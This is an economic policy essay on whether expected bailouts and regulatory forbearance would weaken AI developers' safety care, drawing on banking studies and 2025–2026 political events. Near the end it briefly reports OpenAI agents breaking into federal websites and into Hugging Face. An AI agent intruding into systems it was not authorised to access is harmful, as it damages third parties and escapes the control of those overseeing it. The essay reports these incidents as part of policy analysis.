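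For an AI developer, the outside shock might be a stock market crash or a war that cut off its supply of chips. Suppose the profits at stake are $45 billion a year, investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and each year there is also a 5 percent chance that such a shock destroys the company. Dividing the annual profit by the sum of the two rates gives a *V* of $300 billion. If the state promises to rescue the company from outside shocks, the 5 percent drops out of the sum and *V* rises to $450 billion. As long as the developer expects no help after a disaster it causes itself, it has $650 billion to lose, and the chance of such a disaster that it accepts falls from 0.2 to 0.15 percent.

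A developer may doubt that the state would keep to this distinction. If officials would save it from a crash, they would probably save it from its own mistakes too. This expectation raises *b* along with *V*, so care increases only if (1 − *b*) times the new *V* is more than the old *V*.

In the example, *V* grew by a factor of 1.5. If the developer expects a bailout to restore a fifth of its value after its own disaster, *V* needs to grow by a factor of only 1.25 to offset the bailout's effect on its caution. Its total loss is 0.8 × $450 billion + $200 billion = $560 billion, and the chance of disaster it accepts falls to 0.18 percent. If it expects a bailout to restore half, *V* would have to double. Its total loss is then only $425 billion, and the accepted chance rises to 0.24 percent. The same promise about outside shocks can therefore make a developer more or less careful, depending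 on how much help it infers it would get after its own accident.

The prospect of a bailout can also make a firm more careful when another firm's failure could bring it down. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, compare a bank in this position to a passenger on a plane that is likely to crash, who has little reason to watch her cholesterol at dinner unless she has a parachute. In their model, each of two banks decides how closely to monitor its loans. If one fails, its failure may spread to the other, however careful the other has been. The government can stop the spread by rescuing the failed bank, but the rescue lets that bank's owners keep part of the profit they would have made. For any given conduct by the other bank, a higher chance of rescue makes a bank more careful if the risk of being brought down by the other's failure exceeds the share of profit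 its owners would keep if it failed and was rescued.

For example, if the other bank has a 20 percent chance of failing and half of such failures would spread, the outside risk is 10 percent. A rescue would then encourage care if it left owners with 5 percent of their profits, but discourage it if it left them with 30 percent. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski also let banks pay to reduce their exposure to each other. Expecting a rescue makes banks do less of this too, but it can still increase care overall if such protection is expensive enough. They think the result best fits a banking system close to a crisis, with rules that leave the owners of failed banks very little.

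It is less clear that AI developers depend on each other in this way. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski observe that a car company's bankruptcy is an opportunity for its competitors, while a large bank's failure threatens other banks. A developer that simply ran out of money would resemble the car company. A disaster might be more like a bank failure if it led a government to shut down every frontier developer. A promise to spare the companies that had not caused the disaster would then work like the parachute.

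State support might also improve safety by easing financial distress. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of either an accident or poor profits. Owners who want to keep their future profits may take more care than is efficient when accidents are the main threat, but they take too little when poor profits are, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout adds that studies find less safe products or more workplace injuries at financially distressed firms, though other effects of tight budgets could explain this. An AI developer that is running through its investors' money may be in a similar position. State support could give it time to test its models properly, but it could also spend the money on a larger model.

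### Two channels of forbearance

The share *f* covers only penalties and restrictions after a disaster. A state can also decline to enforce safety rules before anything has gone wrong, which affects developers' care differently.

Weaker penalties after a developer causes harm create moral hazard in much the same way as a bailout. The more leniency the developer expects, the less it expects to lose and the less care it takes. Penalties can also be missing for reasons other than forbearance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that hopes nobody will trace the harm is not counting on help from the state. *R* should therefore include only the penalties the developer would expect if the authorities enforced the law in the normal way.

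Suppose the law also requires enough testing and safeguards to bring the chance of disaster down to 0.05 percent. Compliance costs $4.6 billion, about $1.4 billion more than the developer would choose to spend. The extra care reduces its expected losses by $750 million, so the rule leaves it roughly $640 million worse off. If the regulator never enforces the rule, the developer returns to the level of care it prefers, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.05 to 0.2 percent. The chance doesn't rise further because the developer still has $500 billion of its own to lose.

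Expected forbearance creates moral hazard only if the developer would otherwise have complied. If the developer never faced a serious prospect of enforcement, the problem is under-regulation.

Suppose the penalty for breaking the rule is a delayed release that would cost the developer $2 billion. The developer will comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 32 percent, because its expected loss would then exceed the $640 million it gains by breaking the rule. At first it puts the chance at 50 percent and plans the extra tests. Then it wins several large government contracts, decides that officials can no longer do without it, and lowers its estimate to 25 percent. Although neither the rule nor the technology has changed, it cancels the tests, which makes a disaster four times as likely.

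A small shift in expectations can therefore matter more under a fixed rule than under penalties. If the developer expects the state to waive three-quarters of its penalties instead of half, the accepted chance rises from 0.25 to 0.29 percent. Under a fixed rule, the same shift may have no effect or may end compliance altogether.

Rules and penalties also influence different kinds of care. Shavell points out that courts cannot include in a standard of care anything they cannot observe. The same limit applies to a regulator judging how thoroughly a company ran its tests. Strict liability, which makes injurers pay however careful they were, also encourages care that courts can't observe, because all care lowers the damages injurers expect to pay. Waiving a rule therefore mainly affects care that the regulator can observe, while waiving penalties also weakens care that it can't.

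*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the conditions that determine whether penalties for harm or safety rules work better, including who knows more about the risk and whether the injurer could pay for the harm. These two conditions conflict for frontier AI. Developers know more than regulators, which favours penalties, but the worst disasters would cost more than any developer could pay, which favours rules. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use both. A developer that expects to escape the rule but not the penalties still has reason to keep the chance at 0.2 percent. If it also expects the state to waive half the penalties, it will accept 0.25 percent.

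### Forbearance where no bailout is possible

Suppose everyone is certain that the government would let the developer go bankrupt, so *b* is zero. If the developer expects the state to waive all its penalties, its loss falls to $300 billion and it accepts a chance of 0.33 percent. That is more than it would accept if it expected no leniency from regulators but a bailout that restored half its value. A firm promise never to rescue a developer would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

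Forbearance matters most to companies that are unlikely to go bankrupt. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer with a rich parent, as Google DeepMind has, $50 billion through insolvency and $200 billion through penalties and restrictions. Without protection, the developer accepts a 0.4 percent chance of disaster. A bailout that restored half its insolvency loss would raise this to only 0.44 percent, but forbearance that halved its loss from penalties and restrictions would raise it to 0.67 percent.

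An unenforced rule also saves the developer money before any disaster, so it can weaken care even where no payment could repair the harm.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the developer knows the true chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the developer underestimates that chance tenfold, putting the starting chance at 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent. It then spends only $920 million on care and believes it has cut the chance to 0.2 percent, when the real figure is 2 percent. This error does far more damage than both kinds of protection in the table. If the developer puts the starting chance at 0.2 percent or less, it spends nothing on care even without protection, so expecting a bailout cannot make it spend less.

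The model also leaves out rivals. A race makes delay more expensive, which the model can represent only as a higher *k*. If *k* doubled, the accepted chance would double to 0.4 percent, and a developer that also expected both kinds of protection would accept 0.8 percent. But competition may not always reduce care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. The paper covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

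The model also treats the developer as a single person, although the managers who set a release date may have different interests from the owners. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's growth may have little to lose from a disaster five years away.

People also care about things other than money. The expert who complained of "privatized profits but socialized harms" added that every employee of an AI developer is in danger from the recklessness of all the others. Suppose the people in charge care enough about other people, or about their own safety, to count a tenth of society's $5 trillion loss as their own. They would then have $1 trillion at stake and accept a 0.1 percent chance of that loss. Both kinds of protection together would raise that chance only to 0.13 percent, because the state can restore their company's value and waive its fines but cannot undo the harm they fear.

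## What guaranteed banks did

Banks offer the best evidence on how firms behave when they expect a rescue, because governments have granted, withdrawn and hinted at bank guarantees for decades. Most studies find that protected banks take more risk, but some find no difference and a few find the opposite. How far this evidence applies to AI developers depends on why protected banks took more risk, and part of the reason is how banks borrow.

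### How a guarantee makes a bad gamble pay

Suppose a bank has $100 to lend, of which $5 belongs to its shareholders and $95 is borrowed. It can make safe loans that will certainly return $103, or risky loans that return $112 four times in five and only $60 otherwise. The risky loans are worse on average, with an expected return of $101.60. (All these figures are invented.)

The bank's lenders want to earn 2 percent on average. If the state guarantees their money, they charge 2 percent whatever the bank does with it, so the bank owes them $96.90. Safe loans then leave the shareholders $6.10. Risky loans leave them $15.10 four times in five and nothing otherwise, an average of $12.08, so the shareholders prefer the risky loans. When those loans go bad, the state pays the lenders the missing $36.90.

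A guarantee removes lenders' reason to charge a bank more when they see it making risky loans. Without one, they charge almost 12 percent to make up for the times they get back only $60. That cuts the shareholders' average to $4.70, less than they would make from safe loans, so the bank makes safe loans.

Such market discipline depends on lenders systematically spotting risky behaviour, as Kupiec explains in *Depositor discipline and the banking panic of 2023* (2023). If they can't tell safe loans from risky ones in time, the bank may gamble even without a guarantee.

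### Banks that took more risk

Banks need rescuing only when they are already in trouble, so comparing rescued banks with other banks would prove little. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) instead estimated each German bank's chance of a rescue if it got into difficulty, partly from facts about its state that should have no direct effect on its lending. An earlier version of the study, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), lists these facts, which include state elections, the parties in power and how often troubled banks in the state had received help before. Rescues were less common around elections, for example. Dam and Koetter then checked whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

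In a sample of 3,517 banks between 1995 and 2006, banks with a higher expected chance of rescue were more likely to fall into official distress. When that chance rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above (roughly 38 to 89 percent in the paper's 2011 version), the probability of distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. That is an increase of about two-fifths for a very large change in expectations.

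The rescuers in this study were insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, so it shows how banks respond to an expected rescue, but not specifically to one paid for by the state. Dam and Koetter also assume that politics affects rescues without affecting how banks lend, which is debatable in a country where local politicians often sit on banks' supervisory boards. Their result held when they left out the savings banks, which local governments own. But the effect came mainly from cooperative banks, and Dam and Koetter found none among publicly incorporated banks. They attribute this to the small number of such banks, only 4 percent of the sample, but these are also the banks whose ownership is most like an AI developer's.

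A European court case that ended state guarantees for Germany's savings banks provided a cleaner test, because no financial crisis had caused the change. Most of the banks were also small, so they had little reason to expect a state rescue without the guarantees. The guarantees had been so complete that the banks could not legally become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered the guarantees to end, with a transition period until 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) studied what the banks did next.

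The study's longer 2012 working paper covers 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. After the ruling, the average customer's Z-score, a measure of financial health based on company accounts, rose by 7.7 percent. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. The interest customers paid above the risk-free rate rose by 0.88 percentage points, although they were now safer borrowers. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and, above all, become choosier about new ones. They did this during a recession, when one would expect the quality of borrowers to fall. The banks that had lent most riskily before the ruling changed the most.

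Over the same period, 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee became riskier. This supports the view that the ruling made the savings banks more cautious, but some of the other banks may have taken on the customers the savings banks turned away. If so, removing the guarantee reduced risk in the whole banking system by less than the gap between the two groups suggests.

Gropp and colleagues also looked for signs that lenders had become more attentive to risk. The savings banks came to rely more on insured deposits and less on debt whose price depends on risk, as one would expect if uninsured lenders had become more demanding. The average gap between the yield on their bonds and that on risk-free debt rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the ruling. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because debts from before July 2001 stayed guaranteed, so bonds already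 trading should have been as safe as before.

The third major study covers the US financial crisis. In late 2008 the Treasury began investing $205 billion in banks that applied for help. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares banks that won approval with similar banks that did not. The 2012 version covers 521 publicly traded banks but leaves out 17 of the largest institutions, some of which regulators had pressed to take part. Of the 521 banks, 416 applied and the government approved 329.

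Banks approved for government capital did not lend noticeably more than rejected banks, but they lent to riskier people. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also moved money from Treasury bonds into riskier securities. The government capital raised their ratio of capital to assets by 13.6 percent relative to the rejected banks, which would have made them look safer to regulators, yet their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. Much of the extra risk came from holding riskier assets within categories that the official ratios treated as equally risky.

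The government turned down weak banks, which may have had to become more cautious whatever they expected from the state. Duchin and Sosyura tried to allow for this by matching banks on their finances and by using their political connections to predict approval. The 51 banks that won approval but did not take the money increased their risk about as much as the banks that took it. The cash therefore can't explain the increase, but a signal that the government would stand behind approved banks could.

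Two broader studies found similar results. *Do "Too-Big-to-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk?* (2014) finds that when a bank's rating for likely government support rises by one notch, its share of impaired loans goes up by about 8 percent, an effect still present two years later. Esade's *Risky business* describes a study by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, which found that the stocks of bailed-out banks became more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain.

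### Banks that stayed careful

The United States had federal deposit insurance for about fifty years before it had serious trouble with it. Banks paid a flat rate however risky they were, so they had a motive to gamble the whole time. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that the trouble began only in the early 1980s because competition had made a banking licence less valuable. As their expected profits shrank, banks had less to lose by failing, so they made riskier loans and held less capital. He tested this on 85 large US banking groups from 1970 to 1986.

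In Keeley's account, guarantees still contribute to risk-taking, because a bank with little to lose can fund gambles far more cheaply when the state backs its deposits. But the account suggests that a guarantee may do little harm while a firm has a valuable future to protect. González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, found a similar pattern among 251 banks in 36 countries. Where regulators restricted banks more tightly, bank licences were worth less and banks took more risk.

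This could make removing a guarantee dangerous. The 2001 ruling also applied to the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that serve the savings banks. The economist Christa Hainz describes how the Landesbanken lost credit ratings, future profits and cheap funding, but could issue guaranteed bonds for four more years. Such a bank has less to protect and, for a while, still has cheap money to take risks with. A government that slowly ended its support for AI developers might create the same combination.

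Help that comes with close supervision can also make banks safer. Duchin and Sosyura discuss research by Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck on German banks that had to accept new capital. These were the weakest 7 percent of banks, and they generally took less risk afterwards, at least outside financial crises. American banks approved for help learned that they were considered healthy or important enough to back, while the German banks learned that they were in trouble and that regulators were watching. This difference may be why similar amounts of help had opposite effects.

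Gropp and colleagues list other studies that found no harm. In some of them, government-owned banks were no riskier than private ones, or the apparent difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how each country supervised its banks. Government ownership is an imperfect proxy for a guarantee, since it also changes who runs the bank and for what purpose. I give these cross-country comparisons less weight than the savings bank study, in which the same banks lost a guarantee on a known date.

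### Reforms after 2008 and the rescue of 2023

After the 2008 crisis, governments tried to make rescues less likely by requiring the largest banks to hold more capital, supervising them more closely and preparing ways to close a failing bank at its creditors' expense. The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, concluded that these reforms had reduced moral hazard. Few large banks had failed since the reforms, so it relied on indirect evidence, such as what lenders charged the banks. The pandemic did not clearly test the reforms because, as the Board acknowledged, banks came through it partly thanks to unprecedented public support.

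Researchers usually measure the value of an expected rescue by the funding advantage, the amount a large bank saves on borrowing because lenders expect the rescue. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail* reports 106 estimates from 19 studies, ranging from about zero to 3.5 percentage points. The Financial Stability Board's draft report, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), found that the advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the financial crisis. It warned against assuming that the reforms had caused the fall. Hellwig (2021) criticised the draft in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* and argued that the too-big-to-fail problem remained.

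Later work finds a clearer change. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimate that the largest US banks pay about 170 percent more for wholesale debt than they did before the crisis, after adjusting for their risk of insolvency. Lenders evidently think a rescue is less certain after fifteen years of reform by many governments, but the model still puts the chance of a bailout at about 87 percent on average, according to the American Economic Association's summary. These prices reflect only what lenders expect. Changes in the banks' own conduct are harder to attribute to the weaker expectation of rescue, because the reforms also raised capital requirements at the same time.

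The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 raised doubts about whether large depositors restrain banks at all. Chang, Cheng and Hong (2023) found that banks with more uninsured deposits had riskier shares before the crisis, along with higher profits and executive pay. One would expect the reverse if uninsured depositors penalized risk. They may have tolerated it because they expected a rescue. Ohlrogge (2025), in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, shows that uninsured depositors at failed US banks normally lost money until 2008, but the authorities have routinely protected them since. He estimates that the cost of dealing with failed banks has risen by at least $45 billion as the practice spread.

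But Silicon Valley Bank's customers were not certain of a rescue. Carvalho (2023) notes that they withdrew $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of all deposits, which they would have had no reason to do if they were sure their money was safe. Chang and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on a guarantee, in which banks that are good at taking risks attract large depositors who also want loans. All this evidence concerns conduct before the rescue, so it cannot show whether the rescue led other banks to take more risks.

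### From bank balance sheets to AI developers

The cheap-debt mechanism depends on a firm having borrowed most of its money. Suppose the bank in the earlier example had put up $50 of its own and borrowed only $50. It would owe its lenders $51 and collect $60 even if the risky loans failed, so the lenders would always be repaid and a guarantee would be worth nothing to them. The shareholders would bear any losses themselves. Safe loans would leave them $52 and risky ones an average of $50.60, so they would choose the safe loans with or without a guarantee.

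A developer that raises most of its money by selling shares is closer to this second case. A promise to protect its lenders would have little effect on its incentives, although a promise to protect its shareholders could still change them. Hett and Schmidt provide some support for this. They measured how closely the price of a firm's debt followed the price of its shares, which indicates whether lenders fear losses. Among financial firms, this link weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 and almost vanished after Lehman Brothers failed later that year. They found no comparable change among non-financial firms, though perhaps only because nobody expected the state to rescue those.

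A bank's bad loans threaten its own creditors first, so creditors who protect themselves also discourage the bank from taking too much risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people with no connection to the developer. The developer's lenders would care about that harm only to the extent that lawsuits, fines or a shutdown might stop the company repaying them, so they would ignore most of it even without a guarantee.

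Lenders would also find the danger from an AI developer hard to judge. About 8 percent of German banks entered official distress in an average year, which gave lenders and researchers many failures to study, and a bank's loans show up in its customers' accounts. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a standard measure of how carefully a developer has tested its models. State protection cannot reduce lenders' discipline much if they were never able to exert it.

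Bank supervisors tend to act late even though they have extensive data. Rosengren and Comati argue in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that US supervisors intervene firmly when risks have turned into losses, rather than when a bank first takes them on. If supervisors wait for losses from a tail risk, the first loss may be the catastrophe they needed to prevent.

The banks in these studies took extra risks despite capital rules and regular inspections. AI developers face no equivalent, so they may have more room than banks to respond to an expected rescue. The American banks also took their extra risk in ways that the official ratios did not measure. A developer that had to pass a fixed set of government tests could do something similar by passing them all and cutting back on safety work that the tests did not cover.

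The evidence on forbearance is thinner, because most of these studies are about money. The closest finding is from Dam and Koetter, who also looked at how regulators responded to badly behaved banks. Fines weakened the link between expected rescue and risk on almost every measure they tried. Action against a bank's managers, such as limiting their responsibilities, weakened it only on their main measure. Warnings, the mildest response, did not affect it on the main measure. If penalties keep protected firms careful, a firm that expects the state to waive them should be less careful, but the study did not test this inference.

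The evidence from banks is good reason to believe that firms respond to protection they expect, even when no law promises it. This makes it more likely that a developer expecting a rescue would take less care, provided its owners or managers expected to benefit from the rescue. The evidence can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, and it is a weak guide to whether lenders would cause it at a developer that borrows little. A developer that borrowed heavily to build data centres would be more like a bank, and its lenders' expectations would matter more.

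## What protection AI developers have reason to expect

Moral hazard depends on whether developers expect the state to rescue or spare them, which executives rarely discuss in public. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of what companies have asked governments for, how officials have answered, and how governments have treated developers so far. A request is weak evidence on its own, because a company that was certain of protection would have little need to ask for it. Governments' actions are better evidence, because every developer can watch them and adjust its expectations.

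### The "backstop" episode of November 2025

OpenAI was seeking federal help before the word "backstop" made news. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, listed its requests in a letter to the company. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27 it asked the administration to extend a 35 percent tax credit, which Congress had created for chip factories, to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical equipment for data centres.

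On November 5 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance the company's expansion. The interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", and she replied, "Exactly." According to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*, Friar said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more with the same amount of equity.

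Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours, writing that it had "muddied the point" that American strength in technology needed both private companies and the government to play their part. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, announced that there would be no federal bailout for AI. On November 6 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*, "If we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail." The one exception he allowed, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*, was loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, which he said OpenAI had discussed.

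Within weeks Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and wrote, "We can’t afford to go backwards." Some people took this as a hint of government support. The next day he said he was puzzled by that reading, Asianet Newsable reported, since he had already opposed a bailout and did not think the industry needed one.

The effect Friar described is the same one that guarantees have on banks' borrowing, but OpenAI had comparatively little debt of its own. Warren cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres, which benefited OpenAI. A backstop would mostly have reassured the partners' lenders. It would have made OpenAI's growth cheaper, but the request is weak evidence that OpenAI expected help after an accident.

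Warren also noted that Altman's denial ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole. OpenAI would gain a great deal from those because it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In an earlier letter to Sacks, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until officials had no choice but to step in. Sacks had not replied by late January.

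A remark Altman made before the episode matters more for safety decisions. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 17 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman answered that when something becomes large enough, the government is in effect the insurer of last resort, "whether or not they are on paper", and that he expected this to happen with AI. This is very close to the definition of an implicit guarantee. Altman also said that he meant it differently from Cowen and did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies.

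CIOL, a technology news site, reports that in his November post Altman wanted no rescue from commercial failure but accepted a role for the state in catastrophes that only a government could handle, such as a nationwide cyberattack carried out with AI. That division is sensible, but the expected help would come in the cases where developers' care matters most. His remarks don't make clear whether he expected the state to recover its costs from OpenAI.

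Officials have since had more reason to fear a collapse. Fortune (2026) reported that spending on computers, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2 percent US growth rate in the first quarter of 2026. A developer could reasonably infer that Washington would try to keep AI investment going, but would have less reason to expect it to save any particular company.

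### Would a government stake make a rescue likelier?

*Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) recounts reports that Altman first suggested federal shareholdings to President Trump in early 2025, months before Friar's remark. Under the plan being discussed, AI companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the returns might fund dividends for American households. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much harsher bill that would make the largest AI companies surrender 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, which would get votes and seats on their boards. Three days later, Trump said that making the public a partner in AI would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

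In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was proposing that the US government take a 5 percent stake in each of the leading AI companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In an interview that TIME (2026) published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

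Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies with such heavy losses "a bailout in a blazer". The phrase fits shares that the government buys from a company short of cash, but not shares that a company gives away, because then it receives no public money.

Even so, a small donated stake could change what a developer expects, because it gives officials a financial reason to go easy on the developer, though only a weaker one to bail it out. Suppose the government owns 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion (the figures are invented). Its $50 billion in shares would not by themselves justify spending $200 billion to rescue the company. But if a regulator suspended the developer's best model and the company lost a fifth of its value, the government would lose $10 billion, which it could avoid by leaving the model alone. Households that received dividends might also object to the suspension.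 Trump argued for the plan by saying that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success.

Other kinds of government stake could make owners expect less protection. Sanders wants the government to be able to block decisions that could harm the public, and owners who had given up half their shares would keep less of whatever a rescue saved. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes full public ownership if the two companies fail commercially. A takeover could keep their models and staff at work while leaving shareholders with nothing, much as the FDIC's purchase of Continental Illinois did. The prospect of a takeover might still reassure a developer's lenders and customers.

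OpenAI's motive for offering 5 percent is unclear. It might have meant the shares as payment for protection, or as a way to head off a demand for half of the business. The second motive cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman raised the idea more than a year before Sanders announced his bill.

### The campaigns against a bailout

By the summer of 2026 there was organised opposition to a rescue. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration was hampered by the perception that it had rescued the bankers, and that Democrats should refuse to bail out the AI industry. Their organisation, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the appeal on November 20 in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), which asks Democrats to reject public funding in advance and under all circumstances.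 The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* urges voters to demand a public pledge from their representatives. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government shareholdings would concentrate power in Washington.

These campaigns show that people on both sides think a bailout is possible, but the campaigns also make one politically harder. Developers therefore have less reason to expect a rescue that needs a vote in Congress. The pledges might matter less for help that an administration could give under existing law. OpenAI had already asked the White House for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to support industries important to national defence.

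### Reasons to expect forbearance

No senior official openly promised a bailout, but President Trump did oppose regulation. In the TIME interview he said that regulators "can put you out of business", though he added that companies had to be responsible for themselves. He also said that the United States was far ahead of the rest of the world in AI and that he wanted to keep winning. A developer with a leading American model could infer from this that Washington would hesitate to restrict it.

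In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that urged Congress to override state laws on AI development. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from the following month, argues that doing so would leave a dangerous gap in oversight, because the administration wanted neither the states nor Congress to oversee frontier AI. The essay's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic chose to give it only to selected companies that run critical infrastructure, but no regulator could have required this. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to disclose information about their models, but neither law let regulators stop a release.

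Much of this is under-regulation, but the effort to override state laws is closer to forbearance because it would cancel duties legislatures have already created. If a developer cut its testing because it expected Congress to cancel those duties, that would be moral hazard.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 offered more direct protection. According to PPC Land (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

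This would have given developers strange incentives, because their expected liability would have fallen away just as the harm became catastrophic. Suppose a developer was careless but not reckless, and its model helped someone make a chemical weapon. If the weapon injured 90 people, they could still try to sue, but if it injured 100, the shield would apply and the developer would owe them nothing. By contrast, laws on oil spills and nuclear accidents make companies pay regardless of intent.

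Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and instead supported Senate Bill 3261, which would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks, and make developers liable if their models seriously harmed children.

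Both bills were still before the legislature in mid-April 2026, and SB 3444 faced a committee deadline on April 24. Its sponsor, State Senator Bill Cunningham, expected changes and thought it "highly unlikely" that a final version would give developers sweeping relief from liability. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed such an exemption. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it wanted protection from lawsuits, but these responses gave the company little reason to expect that protection in Illinois.

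### Reasons to doubt it

The Trump administration opposed regulation, but it treated Anthropic more harshly than any regulator had. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

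Anthropic could not expect much favour after the penalty, but the penalty did not reward careful testing, because the company could have avoided it by dropping a restriction on how people used its models. Such a penalty may even make developers less careful, because a developer that might lose business for political reasons has a less valuable future to protect.

The government went further in June with an executive order that set up a voluntary system under which developers would show it their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of its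 GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It concludes that the voluntary system had become a licensing system in practice.

Just Security described a government with no power to stop a model's release, but two months later officials had found a way to force models off the market. This is strong evidence that developers should not count on the federal government to leave them alone. It is less clear what a developer should do to avoid the same treatment. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the system worked. The system encourages care if officials restrict models with weak safeguards, but it mainly encourages good relations with officials if they restrict companies they dislike.

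When TIME's interviewers raised reports that OpenAI agents had broken into federal websites, Trump said companies that allowed this could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them". He added that he did not have to destroy the industry, so a developer might expect a penalty that would hurt it but leave it in business.

State governments can act even when the federal government does not. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state blamed inadequate safeguards and called the attack foreseeable. Unlike the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, this case depends on how careful the developer was. It gives other developers a reason to improve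 their safeguards even before a court rules, though that reason would weaken if Congress barred states from bringing such cases.

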